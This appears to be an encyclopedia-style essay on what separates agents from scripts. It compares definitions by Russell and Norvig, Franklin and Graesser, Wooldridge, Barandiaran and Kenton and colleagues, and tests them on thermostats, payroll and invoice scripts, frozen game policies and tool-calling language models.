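# Agents that do not reason, and how they differ from scripts

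## What agent, script and reasoning mean

In artificial intelligence, an agent is roughly a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them. A script is a program whose steps, branches and order its author fixed before it runs. Particular systems can be hard to classify by these definitions. A household thermostat reads the temperature and switches a furnace on or off. A 20,000-line accounting script reads suppliers' invoices and sends out payments. Both turn inputs into outputs by rules that people wrote, and the script has far more rules, yet many writers call the thermostat an agent and would not call the script one.

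*Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides by Russell, Norvig and Roli, lists thermostats as agents, along with humans and robots. *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, also treats the thermostat as an agent, with a built-in preference for a pleasant room. *OntoLogX* (2025), a paper on extracting structured information from security logs, however, distinguishes AI agents from "deterministic automation scripts, which follow rigid workflows", although a plain thermostat follows its one rule at least as rigidly.

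Weber's *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (2026) surveys software built on large language models, which are systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and finds that authors do not agree on what "agent" means. Some use the word for any component that takes a prompt and returns a response. Others require the component to use external software, to plan, or to have some control over what happens next. Weber uses the broadest definition, under which a program that asks a model to summarise one e-mail contains an agent.

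### Environment, percept, action and policy

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, defines an agent as anything one can view as perceiving an environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. This definition cannot distinguish agents from other things until its terms have fixed meanings.

A system's environment is whatever it senses and acts on outside a stated boundary. The furnace is part of a thermostat's environment if the boundary encloses only the box on the wall, but if the boundary also encloses the furnace, the environment starts with the air the furnace heats. Researchers who train robots often count everything the controller cannot change at will as environment, including the robot's own motors. For software, the environment may be a file system, a website or a company's accounts.

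A percept is what a system receives from its environment at one moment. *Agents and Environments*, another section of Poole and Mackworth's book, distinguishes the percept from the stimulus, such as light, a bump or words typed on a keyboard, which sensors convert into a percept. The two can differ widely. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook by Gene Franklin, David Powell and Abbas Emami-Naeini, describes a thermostat set to 68°F in a living room with a roaring fire. The thermostat's percept is the temperature at one spot on one wall, so somebody in the study freezes.

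An action is anything the system does that can change its environment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) gives fetching information from a website and clicking a button as typical actions of current AI agents, and calls the software they use to carry out such actions "tools".

A policy is the rule, written or learned, that gives an action for each percept or for each history of percepts. For a thermostat with setpoint $s$, measured temperature $T$ and a small margin $d$, it has three parts:

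- if $T < s - d$, turn the furnace on;
- if $T > s + d$, turn the furnace off;
- otherwise, leave the furnace as it is.

The third part shows why a policy may need more than the current percept. At exactly the setpoint the furnace may be burning or not, depending on whether the room was last too cold or too warm, so the device has to store that one fact. *GraphFlow* (2026), a proposal for workflows whose correctness engineers can verify formally, writes the general case as

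$$a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = U(m_t, o_t, a_t).$$

Here $o_t$ is the percept at step $t$, $m_t$ is the stored state, $\pi$ is the policy, $a_t$ is the action, and $U$ is the rule that updates the stored state afterwards. In the thermostat, $m_t$ only needs to record whether the furnace is on. The notation is the same whether a programmer wrote $\pi$ or training produced it, and whether computing it takes a single comparison or an hour of calculation.

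The thermostat is also part of a closed loop, because what it does changes what it senses next, which in turn affects what it does. In an example that Franklin, Powell and Emami-Naeini use, it is 50°F outside and the house has been at 55°F overnight when the setpoint rises to 65°F at 6 a.m. The reading is now below the setpoint, so the thermostat opens the gas valve. Heat enters the house faster than it leaks out, which raises the next reading. Once the reading is slightly above 65°F, the furnace goes off and the room cools. When the reading falls slightly below 65°F, the furnace comes on again. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of an online companion to a textbook on feedback, calls a system open loop when something breaks this circle. A boiler on a timer is open loop because it burns for its set hour regardless of the temperature in the house.

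Using feedback can make a large difference even when the rule is very simple. A worked example in the engineering textbook compares two cruise controls, neither of which predicts anything. With one that sets the throttle from the desired speed alone, the car slows from 65 to 60 miles per hour on a 1% slope. With one that also reads the speedometer and opens the throttle in proportion to the shortfall, the car slows by about a twentieth of a mile per hour on the same slope.

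A program can be a script and also run in a closed loop. Whether it is a script depends on who set its steps and when, and it runs in a closed loop if its outputs affect its later inputs. A workflow is a script in which some steps call a language model but the code fixes the order of the steps.

### Three senses of reasoning

In most of the literature, reasoning in the broad sense means working through intermediate steps before acting, such as comparing possible actions and their results. The word covers at least three different things, and a system can have any one of them without the others.

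One sense of reasoning is written reasoning, the text that a language model produces as intermediate steps before it acts or answers. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists it under its usual technical name, chain-of-thought, and describes it as a way to improve performance on tasks and to give people or monitoring software something to review. Text that a company keeps from its customers is still written reasoning, because somebody could read it.

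Reasoning can also mean search over possible futures. Before moving a piece, a chess program can copy the current position, try a move on the copy, try each reply, and score the resulting positions. To do this, it needs a world model, which is an internal representation it can use to predict the results of its actions, and a procedure that uses the model repeatedly. The program may never produce a sentence, but its search is in the code, and an engineer can log every position it considered.

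The loosest of the three senses of reasoning includes any internal computation that predicts results. A neural network turns a percept into an action by passing numbers through many layers of arithmetic. Some of those numbers may track what each action would bring about, even if nobody programmed a search and the network produces no written reasoning. Whether a given network makes such predictions is a question of fact, but examining its inputs and outputs may not be enough to answer it.

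Poole and Mackworth use "reasoning" even more broadly. They define an agent as a coupling of perception, reasoning and acting, and on the same page count the thermostat as an agent. Reasoning must then include comparing one number with another, and every agent reasons by definition. This usage is consistent, but it leaves no way to ask what reasoning adds to an agent.

"Non-reasoning" here therefore means only that no reasoning is visible from outside. Someone who has the system's inputs, outputs and running logs finds no written steps and no search, only a percept and perhaps some stored state going in and an action coming out. Reasoning may still happen inside. There is little doubt about a thermostat, because anyone can read its whole rule, but there is a great deal about a large neural network.

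### Six systems

Six systems, running from a plain program to something that many people now call an agent without hesitation, cover most of the disputed ground.

*Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) made the payroll program a standard example. Once a month, the program reads hours worked and rates of pay, calculates wages and writes the payslips. It then stops until a person or a timer starts it again.

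The thermostat here is the plain kind, whose owner sets the temperature by hand. Newer models, unlike it, change with experience. They learn what temperature to set from their owners' habits, sometimes with the help of a motion detector.

The invoice script is an invented example of a common type of software that companies call robotic process automation. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) describes such software as executing pre-defined steps against relatively stable interfaces. The script collects an invoice from a mailbox, finds the matching purchase order, compares the amounts, and takes one of several hundred branches depending on the supplier, currency, tax status and size of any discrepancy. If the accounting server does not respond, the script waits and resends the request, up to a limit, then passes the invoice to a clerk. Each retry is a small closed loop in which the script acts,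 reads the result of its action, and proceeds accordingly.

The game-playing policy is a neural network that takes in the image on the screen and returns a button press. Engineers trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for the results of its actions. When a choice led to a higher score, training made the network more likely to choose the same way in similar situations. The policy is now frozen, which means that training has stopped and the network stays the same from game to game. It runs no search while it plays. The order of its moves depends on what happens in the game, and nobody wrote it down in advance.

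The language-model workflow handles a company's incoming mail. Weber describes platforms on which events or schedules start such workflows, which then run unattended. A model drafts replies to customers, summarises messages or routes them to the right member of staff. The model's output can decide which branch comes next, but every branch is set in advance, so Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, does not count such systems as agents in the strict sense. In *GraphFlow*, an AI agent, rather than a person, can draw up the workflow's diagram of steps. Ordinary software then runs the diagram and calls a model only at the points marked for it.

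The last system is a language model that calls tools in a loop without written reasoning. A language model can only produce text, as Weber points out, so it acts by writing a call that names a tool and its settings, and the surrounding software carries out the call. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this software the harness. In the cycle that *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) describes, the software keeps a record of the user's request and everything that has happened since. It passes the record to the model, which returns either a final answer or one or more tool calls. If the model returns tool calls, the software runs the tools, adds their results to the record and passes it back to the model, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. The paper calls the model's turn the "reasoning step", which can mislead because a model can return a tool call with no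 other text. The model in this system does so on every turn, with calls to open a file, search for a phrase or change a line.

"Changing with experience" can also mean two things. The tool-calling model's record, $m_t$, grows with each turn, and its later calls depend on the results of earlier ones, but the model itself, $\pi$, does not change during the run. The game-playing network's $\pi$ changed during training.

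| System | What it senses | What it changes | Who fixed the order of its steps | Whether it changes with experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll program | Hours worked, rates of pay | Payslips, payments | Its programmer | No |
| Thermostat | Temperature at one spot | The furnace, and through it the room | Its designer wrote the rule; the temperature decides when each switch comes | No; it stores only whether the furnace is on |
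| Invoice script | Invoices, purchase orders, server replies | Ledger entries, payments, messages to clerks | Its programmers, branch by branch | No; it counts retries within a run |
| Frozen game-playing policy | The image on the screen | The state of the game | Nobody; the trained network gives each move as the situation arises | It did during training and no longer does |
| Language-model workflow | Incoming messages, customer records | Draft replies, summaries, who receives a message | Its developer, or an AI system that drew it up beforehand | No, unless someone edits it |
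| Language model calling tools in a loop | The request, the results of its tool calls | Files, web pages or databases that its permissions cover | The model, call by call, inside a loop that developers wrote | Its record grows during a run; the model stays the same |

People can agree on every entry in this table and still disagree about which of the six are agents. Some count any system that senses and acts in a closed loop over time, however simple the rule connecting the two. Others require that a system adapt to the effects of its actions, so that it would behave differently if the same actions had different effects. Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that agency depends on how one describes a system, and that a system can be called an agent whenever describing it in terms of goals helps to explain or predict its behaviour. Others reserve the word for systems that work out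 their own course of action instead of following one that someone else laid down.

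## The view that sensing and acting in a loop are enough

The widest definition in common use, from Russell and Norvig's *Intelligent Agents*, covers any system that can be viewed as sensing and acting, whether or not it does so in a loop. For software, sensing can mean receiving keystrokes, file contents or network packets, and acting can mean writing a file or sending a packet. The payroll program and the invoice script therefore both qualify as agents.

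They accept such a broad definition because they treat the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. They write that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 when it receives the percept "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. The description is more useful when a system has a lot of computing power and its decisions are hard to get right. On this view, it isn't a mistake to call a payroll program an agent, though doing so may not help anyone understand the program.

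### The reflex agent

The simplest design in Russell and Norvig's chapter is the simple reflex agent, which picks its action by applying condition-action rules to the current percept and ignores everything that came before. Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A on the left and B on the right. Its percept consists of the square it is in and whether that square is dirty. The whole program is:

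1. If the square is dirty, suck up the dirt.
2. Otherwise, if the square is A, move right.
3. Otherwise, if the square is B, move left.

A more general version separates the rules from the code that applies them, so engineers can write new rules for a new task and reuse the rest. One routine turns the percept into a description of the current state, such as a camera image into "the car in front is braking". Another returns the first rule in the list whose condition matches that description. The program then carries out the rule's action, here to start braking, and waits for the next percept. Russell and Norvig add that "rules" and "matching" are only a way of describing the design, and that a few logic gates could do the same job.

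Nothing in this program compares actions or predicts their results. Russell and Norvig nevertheless claim, leaving the proof as an exercise, that the vacuum cleaner can be perfectly rational, meaning that no other agent with the same percepts and built-in knowledge could expect to do better. This holds if it earns one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, its designer knows the layout in advance, and clean squares stay clean. If it also loses a point for each move, the same three rules do badly, because the machine keeps moving between two clean squares. The designer is therefore responsible for choosing rules that fit the task.

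Reflex agents also need the current percept to contain everything relevant to the decision. Without its location sensor, the vacuum cleaner can perceive only "dirty" or "clean". If it always responds to "clean" by moving left and it starts in square A, it pushes against the edge of its world forever. Choosing the direction by a coin flip instead gets it to the other square in two steps on average. The braking rule has a similar weakness, because a single video frame of an older car may not show whether the red lights are brake lights or ordinary tail lights. A car with this rule might brake all the time or never, and it would need to store at least the previous frame to do better.

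The vacuum cleaner is still an agent despite these failures. Russell and Norvig's definition sets no minimum standard of performance, so it includes even a machine stuck against a wall.

### Franklin and Graesser's repair

Colleagues kept asking people who worked on agents how agents differ from ordinary programs, and Franklin and Graesser wanted an answer. Russell and Norvig's definition does not distinguish the two unless someone restricts its terms. A compiler, for example, turns source code into a program that a computer can run. It is an agent under the definition if its environment is whatever supplies the source code and receives the result, reading the code is sensing, and writing the result is acting. Franklin and Graesser pointed out that with terms this loose, every program is an agent.

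They went through ten published definitions and tested several of them with the payroll program. IBM's definition, for instance, required an agent to have some degree of independence. They asked whether a payroll program would have it if it called itself on a certain day of each month.

Their own proposal defines what they call an autonomous agent, and they expected it to fail for some borderline cases. It has five conditions:

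- The system is situated in an environment and is part of it. Whether something is an agent can therefore change with its surroundings. A robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in a place without light.
- It senses that environment, and nobody else has to feed it its input.
- It acts on the environment over time. A software agent, once started, typically keeps running until it stops itself.
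- It acts in pursuit of its own agenda. In animals the agenda comes from evolved drives, and in software it can come from goals that a designer built in.
- Its actions affect what it senses later. This is the requirement of a closed loop.

The payroll program fails two of these conditions. Its output would not normally affect what it reads next time, and after each run it "goes into a coma", in Franklin and Graesser's words, until somebody calls it again. They think that one or both of these conditions exclude most ordinary programs, however broadly one defines an environment.

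A spell checker that a writer runs on a finished document is typically not an agent either, for the same reasons. One that corrects words as the writer types might well be, because it keeps running and the text it reads next includes its own corrections. Both could use the same dictionary and the same rule for choosing a correction, so the difference between them doesn't depend on the task or on how clever the rule is.

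Franklin and Graesser's definition counts a thermostat and a bacterium as agents, even though they describe the thermostat as having one or two senses, a single action and "an absurdly simple control structure". They write that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes." They also state that their definition allows agents that act without consulting any internal model, although some of the definitions they surveyed required reasoning.

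For Franklin and Graesser, a script can be an agent, provided that it keeps running and its actions affect what it later senses. Their paper has a table of nine properties. Every agent must be reactive, autonomous, goal-oriented and continuously running. The other five are optional and include learning, mobility and being "flexible", which the table explains as "actions are not scripted". The paper lists computer viruses among the main classes of software agent. Another of its examples is Sumpy, a program that runs in a Unix file system. Separate parts of it move through the directories, compress files, make backups and put the program to sleep when the machine is busy. Franklin and Graesser count each part as an agent, as well as the whole program.

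### The weak notion of agency

A year earlier, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings had published a survey, also called *Intelligent Agents*, that defined a weak notion of agency by four properties. An agent is autonomous, operating without direct human intervention and with some control over its own actions and internal state. It has social ability, so it can exchange messages with other agents or people in a language made for that purpose. It is reactive, responding in good time to changes in its environment, and pro-active, taking the initiative in pursuit of goals. Wooldridge and Jennings suggested picturing such an agent as a kind of Unix process, a program that runs in the background. They called the notion weak because it leaves out beliefs, intentions and other concepts more usually applied to humans, which many AI researchers of the time wanted to include.

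The weak notion, read literally, is stricter than Franklin and Graesser's definition. It would exclude a thermostat, which has no language for talking to other agents and hardly takes the initiative. But Wooldridge relaxed the requirements in a later textbook chapter, also titled *Intelligent Agents*. There he defines an agent as a computer system that is situated in some environment and can act autonomously there to meet its design objectives. He requires reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability only of an *intelligent* agent. He accepts that any control system can be viewed as an agent, and gives the thermostat as an example.

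His software example is xbiff, a small program for the X Windows system that monitors a user's incoming e-mail and changes an icon when there are unread messages. It gets its percepts by running other programs, and its decision rule is about as simple as the thermostat's. Lillis (2012), in *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems*, reports that Jennings and Wooldridge made the same point elsewhere, saying that xbiff could be described as an agent if intelligence is not also required. Anyone who finds that result absurd has to require more than sensing and acting.

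### Testing the conditions

Franklin and Graesser's definition is the most careful version of this view, so its conditions are worth testing against the cases they are supposed to separate.

One difficulty is that Franklin and Graesser's table requires every agent to be goal-oriented, meaning that it "does not simply act in response to the environment", yet a thermostat seems to do only that. The wording closely follows Wooldridge and Jennings, whom they quote earlier in the paper, and who use it to introduce the requirement that agents take the initiative. Franklin and Graesser's own definition requires an agenda but not initiative. If a thermostat did more than *simply* respond because it uses a setpoint, almost any program with a setting would also meet the table's requirement, including a payroll program that calculates wages using a stored tax rate. It is more sensible to drop the table's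 wording and keep the definition, which openly admits purely reactive agents.

The feedback condition is hard to apply when a program's effects pass through people. When xbiff changes its icon, the mailbox changes only if the user notices the icon and reads the mail. If that counts as xbiff affecting its later input, the payroll program should pass too, because workers who weren't paid in May would record very few hours in June. Franklin and Graesser wrote that a payroll program's output would not *normally* affect its later input, so they presumably meant to exclude such indirect effects. In that case xbiff fails their definition, although it is a standard example of an agent under Wooldridge's.

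A scheduled script that reads its own log is harder to classify. Suppose scheduling software starts a backup script at 2 a.m. every night. The script reads its log to see when it last ran, copies every file that has changed since then, adds a line to the log and exits. Tonight's entry changes what the script will read tomorrow, so the script satisfies the feedback condition if the condition is taken literally. A payroll program that keeps a running total of each worker's pay for the year, in order to calculate tax, satisfies it in the same way.

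The script and its scheduler run all the time if they are counted as one system, although the script alone stops after each run, which would seem to rule it out as an agent. A programmer could also delete the scheduler entry and put the script inside a loop that waits 24 hours between runs. The same files would be copied at the same times, but only the second version would be a continuously running process. Sumpy also sleeps some of the time, and Franklin and Graesser count it as an agent. At least for programs like these, continuity depends on which piece of software does the waiting, and it is hard to see why that should matter to whether something is an agent.

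The feedback condition is easier to repair, using the robot researchers' convention that the environment includes only what the controller cannot change at will. The backup script can change its log at will, so under this convention the log is part of the script's memory, and reading it back is not sensing. Copying files does not change the originals that the script will inspect the next night, so the script no longer meets the feedback condition. The payroll program's yearly totals also stop counting as part of its environment.

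Some scripts still meet these conditions. A clean-up script might run in a loop, checking the disk every hour and deleting the oldest temporary files whenever the disk is more than 90% full. Disk usage also depends on everything else that uses the machine, so the script cannot set it at will, but each deletion lowers the next reading. The script meets every condition that the thermostat meets, although its author fixed every step and branch. Any definition that uses only these conditions to include the thermostat will therefore include some scripts too. The conditions do distinguish systems that regulate something from systems that process a batch of input and stop, but this difference in behavior is not the difference between an agent and a script.

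### Whose agenda

The remaining requirement is that an agent pursue its *own* agenda. This excludes very little, because Franklin and Graesser accept goals that a designer built in, even though it sounds like the condition most likely to exclude scripts, which seem to carry out somebody else's agenda.

Franklin and Graesser discuss an extreme case, an agent whose single drive is to do whatever George tells it. They hold that consulting George and doing what he says both serve the agent's own agenda, and that the agent therefore acts autonomously, though they place it on the fuzzy boundary of the concept. If obeying George can be an agent's own agenda, obeying a programmer presumably can be too. Wooldridge says that every procedure a programmer writes is goal-directed in a thin sense, because the programmer intends some state of affairs to hold when it finishes. On that reading, every working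 program may have an agenda.

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) require much more of an agent than sensing and acting in a loop. They grant that a loose idea of agency had been useful to researchers, because it drew attention to systems embedded in their surroundings and away from abstract symbolic algorithms. But they thought it was too loose for the scientific study of agency in nature, so they set three conditions. The system must define its own individuality, meaning that it distinguishes itself from its environment without relying on an observer to draw the line. It must be an active source of interaction with its environment. And it must regulate that activity in relation to norms, so that some outcomes count as better or worse for the system. They therefore define agency as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment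 and helps to sustain itself as a result.

A bacterium is a good example. Many bacteria swim in a straight line for a moment, turn in a random direction, and swim again, and they turn less often while the concentration of food is rising. This rule is hardly more elaborate than a thermostat's. But the bacterium uses the food it finds to rebuild the membrane and machinery that make it a separate thing, and without food it eventually stops existing, so food is good for it whatever anyone says. Barandiaran and colleagues do not require an agent to reason, and they argue that even minimal protocells, chemical systems simpler than a living cell, can be clear examples of genuine agency.

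The thermostat does much worse. An engineer decided where the device ends, and the previous section showed that the boundary could just as well include the furnace. The thermostat regulates the room, but the householder chose the temperature, so the norm it regulates by is not its own. If the room falls to 5°C, that is bad for the people in it but makes no difference to the thermostat, which would keep working at any setpoint.

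Barandiaran and colleagues do not restrict agency to living things, so an artificial system could qualify in principle, but in practice designed devices are doubtful candidates. A cleaning robot that returns to its charger before the battery runs out keeps itself running, but its designer wrote that rule, and the robot neither makes nor repairs its own parts. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces agency from self-maintaining protocells up to human autonomy and argues that autonomous systems have their own kind of causation, in which norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria. The charging rule looks like a weak candidate for such a norm, because an engineer can delete it without changing anything else about how the robot is built.

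Franklin and Graesser could reply that animals did not choose their drives either, since evolution gave them hunger and fear much as an engineer gives a robot its goals. If the origin of its goals means a robot is not an agent, then a dog is not one either. This is a fair answer to anyone who objects only that somebody else installed the goal, but Barandiaran and colleagues' definition mainly concerns what the goal does for the system. A dog that ignores its hunger dies, whereas a thermostat with a broken rule still exists.

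The stricter definition, however, probably excludes both a payroll program and a language model that calls tools, because neither sustains itself by what it does. This may be the right result for a biologist, but the definition does not help distinguish the two programs from each other. The looser tests of feedback and continuity at least put them in different groups.

### Rule-based automation as an agent

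Some people who write about current AI systems still use the loop as a working criterion for agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid et al., August 2026), written at the Gradient Institute for Australia's industry department, describes an agentic loop in which a system plans how to make progress on its task, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome, and repeats. Under its definition, an AI agent must have such a loop. The paper says that self-driving cars, chess engines and rule-based automation systems all have agentic loops too, and that language-model agents differ in being general-purpose.

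Reid and his co-authors explain that they use the word "plan" to describe behaviour. In their sense, an agent plans if it produces outputs that people would associate with planning if a human had produced them. They make no claim about what happens inside the agent, so planning in this sense does not require reasoning. Since they also count rule-based automation as having the loop, a written rule that selects the next step must be able to serve as the planning stage.

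Their criterion would unexpectedly give the invoice script from the previous section a better claim to be an agent than the e-mail workflow described there. The script has at least a small loop because it retries, while the workflow passes each incoming e-mail through a language model once and files the reply, so it has no loop however capable the model is. Reid and his co-authors value the loop because it allows an agent to solve problems in several steps, try different strategies and adapt them to the outcomes. But when the server does not respond, the invoice script can only try the same thing again or give up.

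## The view that an agent must adapt to what its actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) takes a stricter view of agency, defining agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. This is a reason not to call the invoice script an agent. The script resends a request because its programmers knew that resending sometimes works, and it would go on resending even if the server's owners made every repeated request cancel the invoice. On this view, a closed loop is not enough for agency, because it can keep running with a rule that no longer works.

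This view starts from the idea that an agent acts for reasons, meaning that it picks an action because of what the action will bring about. A firm sets the price that maximises its profit, and it would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The firm's price and the rock's size may both be the best possible, so the difference between them shows only when the world changes.

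### The mouse and the cheese

Kenton and colleagues' smallest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can set off left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up on the side it chose with probability $p = 0.75$, and otherwise slides to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$, and otherwise on the left. A mouse that sets off to the right can get the cheese in two ways. Either it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or it slips and the cheese is on the left:

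$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70.$$

Setting off to the left gives the remaining 0.30. If somebody changes $q$ from 0.9 to 0.1, the two values swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will set off to the left instead. Changing the ice can have the same effect.

| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Value of right | Value of left |
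|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that always headed for the side where the cheese usually is would adapt to the location of its goal but not to the effects of its actions. It would choose correctly in the first two rows and wrongly in the other two, where the ice carries it to the opposite side three times out of four. There, it has to set off left to reach cheese on the right.

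To turn this into an experiment, Kenton and colleagues use two kinds of variable. The ordinary variables are the mouse's choice $D$, its final position $X$, and whether it gets the cheese, $U$, in a single round. Each of these has a mechanism variable, written with a tilde, that determines how it depends on its immediate causes. $\tilde{X}$ is the slipperiness of the ice, $\tilde{U}$ is the rule for placing the cheese, and $\tilde{D}$ is the mouse's decision rule. If an experimenter intervenes on $\tilde{X}$ by changing the ice for every later round, the mouse can learn about the change by playing many rounds. Picking the mouse up once and putting it in the left square is an intervention on $X$, and it gives the mouse nothing to adapt to.

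The experimenter then changes one mechanism, keeps the others fixed, and checks whether the mouse's decision rule changes once the mouse has had time to learn. If it does, the experimenter draws an arrow from that mechanism to $\tilde{D}$. For the mouse, the ice and cheese mechanisms both have arrows to $\tilde{D}$. These arrows run from the consequences of the choice back to the rule for making it, opposite to the direction of physical causation within a round.

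Further experiments test what the mouse is trying to get. In one, the experimenter hands out cheese by coin toss, wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a way of getting cheese. In another, the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the cheese's location, it had been responding because of what its choice could achieve. Given both results, the procedure labels the choice a decision and the cheese its objective.

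Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the right decisions and objectives under five assumptions. One is that every agent chooses the best available policy after any change to the mechanisms, which requires that it can find out about the change. Real animals and programs often don't meet this assumption. A mouse that behaves the same after a change may be no more of an agent than the rock, or it may just be slow to learn.

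### Thermostats, frozen policies and their makers

The definition gives some surprising results for familiar machines. Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is too cold, which makes the room colder, so the heater stays on. According to Kenton and colleagues, the existing thermostat is therefore not an agent. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the altered heater, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent.

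Thermostats that learn from their owners' habits would also fail this test, because those habits tell them nothing about what the heater does.

The frozen game-playing policy does not meet this requirement either. If someone swaps the left and right buttons after training, the network keeps pressing the button that used to work. Training it again in the altered game would produce a different policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the learned policy.

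For the thermostat, this moves agency from the product to its maker, because only the people in that example adapt. The same argument would make an agent of almost any useful object taken together with its designers. Payroll programmers would have written a different program under different tax laws, so the payroll program plus its programmers would count as an agent just as the thermostat plus its designers does. Including the creation process in this way therefore cannot help separate agents from scripts.

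Reinforcement learning is a better case for including it, because the software adapts without a person having to notice what changed. Engineers can run the same training code in the game with swapped buttons, and it produces a policy suited to the new buttons.

Kenton and colleagues also give a practical reason for examining how a system was made. They discuss a recommender that chooses content by how many clicks a model of the user predicts. Researchers had earlier judged this design safe, on the grounds that the system had no incentive to change people's opinions. But developers commonly build the user model from data on how past users behaved. If recommended content had changed people's opinions differently, the data would have been different, and so would the predicted clicks and the recommender trained on them. On that reading, the recommender influences opinions in a goal-directed way.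 Someone who examined only the finished system, and found that it never adapts, could miss this.

### Adapting without reasoning

A system can pass the mouse test with very little inside it. Consider a learner that stores one number for each side, its estimate $V$ of what that side pays. After each try it moves the number halfway toward the reward $r$ it received:

$$V \leftarrow V + \tfrac{1}{2}(r - V).$$

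Suppose that going right has always given a reward of 1 and going left a reward of 0, so the stored values are 1 and 0, and then the rewards switch. After one try of each side, both values are 0.5. After two tries of each, the value for right has fallen to 0.25 and the value for left has risen to 0.75, so a learner that prefers the higher value switches to left.

The learner does have to try both sides, though. If it always took the side with the higher value, it would never switch, because repeatedly halving 1 never brings it down to the 0 stored for left. The designer has to add a rule such as "take the other side every tenth turn", which loses a little reward while nothing changes.

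The learner predicts nothing about ice or cheese. It only compares two stored numbers, much as a thermostat compares a reading with a setpoint. It is also a script, since its author fixed every step in advance and left open only which side would get the higher number. The invoice script could similarly keep a score for each of two accounting servers, send requests to the one that answers more often, and occasionally try the other. If the other server began answering more often, the script would switch to it. A requirement to adapt therefore excludes the plain thermostat but not all scripts.

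Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, would not count the two-value learner as an agent. He holds that systems built only to solve bandit problems are generally not agents, because their choices earn rewards but do not change the situation they face next. In a bandit problem, a system repeatedly chooses among options with different average rewards. Butlin requires an agent's learning to be sensitive to instrumental value, so that the agent comes to take an action partly because of the later rewards the action makes possible.

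Even this doesn't require reasoning. One of Butlin's main examples is Q-learning, which stores an estimated value $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step it moves that value in the direction of the error

$$R + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $Q(s',a')$ is the value of the best action in the new situation, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards.

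Suppose a learner can choose between two doors. The left door gives a reward of 1 and ends the round. The right door gives no reward but leads to a room with a lever that gives 10. All values start at 0, the discount is 0.9, and each update moves a value halfway to its target. The first time the learner goes through the right door, that door's value stays at 0, but pulling the lever raises the lever's value to 5. On the second visit, the error for the right door is $0 + 0.9 \times 5 - 0 = 4.5$, so its value rises to 2.25, while the left door's value can never exceed 1. The learner now prefers a door that has never given a reward, but it still chooses by looking up stored numbers, without working out that the door leads to the lever.

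### Whose knowledge a system runs on

Much of the disagreement about thermostats and frozen policies concerns how much of the useful knowledge belongs to the system rather than its designer. In *Designing Agents*, another section of their textbook, Poole and Mackworth distinguish what an agent knows from what its designer knows. Their example of a highly specialised agent is a traditional thermostat, which may have taken considerable work to design but is useless outside its niche.

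Russell and Norvig use the same distinction in *Intelligent Agents* to define autonomy. An agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than its own percepts. Their examples are insects, whose designer is evolution. A dung beetle fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away, the beetle carries on and mimes plugging the nest. A female sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check it, and comes out to fetch the caterpillar. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back and repeats the routine, and she will do so dozens of times.

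The wasp responds to the caterpillar's new position, so her behaviour is part of a closed loop. But she can't learn that her routine is failing.

Autonomy in this sense is a matter of degree. Russell and Norvig note that an agent with no built-in knowledge would have to act randomly at first, so it makes sense for a designer to provide some, much as evolution gives animals reflexes that keep them alive while they learn. With enough experience, an agent's behaviour can become effectively independent of what it started with. They recommend this independence for rational agents but do not require it of all agents, so the beetle is still an agent, though a fragile one. Their account has since spread well beyond computer science, and Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, found that several writers on governing AI agents rely on it.

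The philosopher Fred Dretske made learning a condition of agency. In several works, including *Machines, Plants and Animals* (1999), he argued that action is behaviour governed by thought. His standard for thought is low and does not require reasoning. As Butlin sets it out, a system must have an internal state that correlates with some feature of its surroundings, and it must learn to produce a behaviour when in that state, partly because the state correlates with the feature.

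A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets these conditions. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, eating them is rewarding, and the bird comes to peck whenever it is in that state. For Dretske, the state now counts as the bird's thought that red pellets are in front of it, and that thought explains the pecking. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, must also have an internal state that correlates with the season and triggers the change. But the plant did not learn to respond this way, and neither did the thermostat, whose internal state causes heating because a designer arranged it that way.

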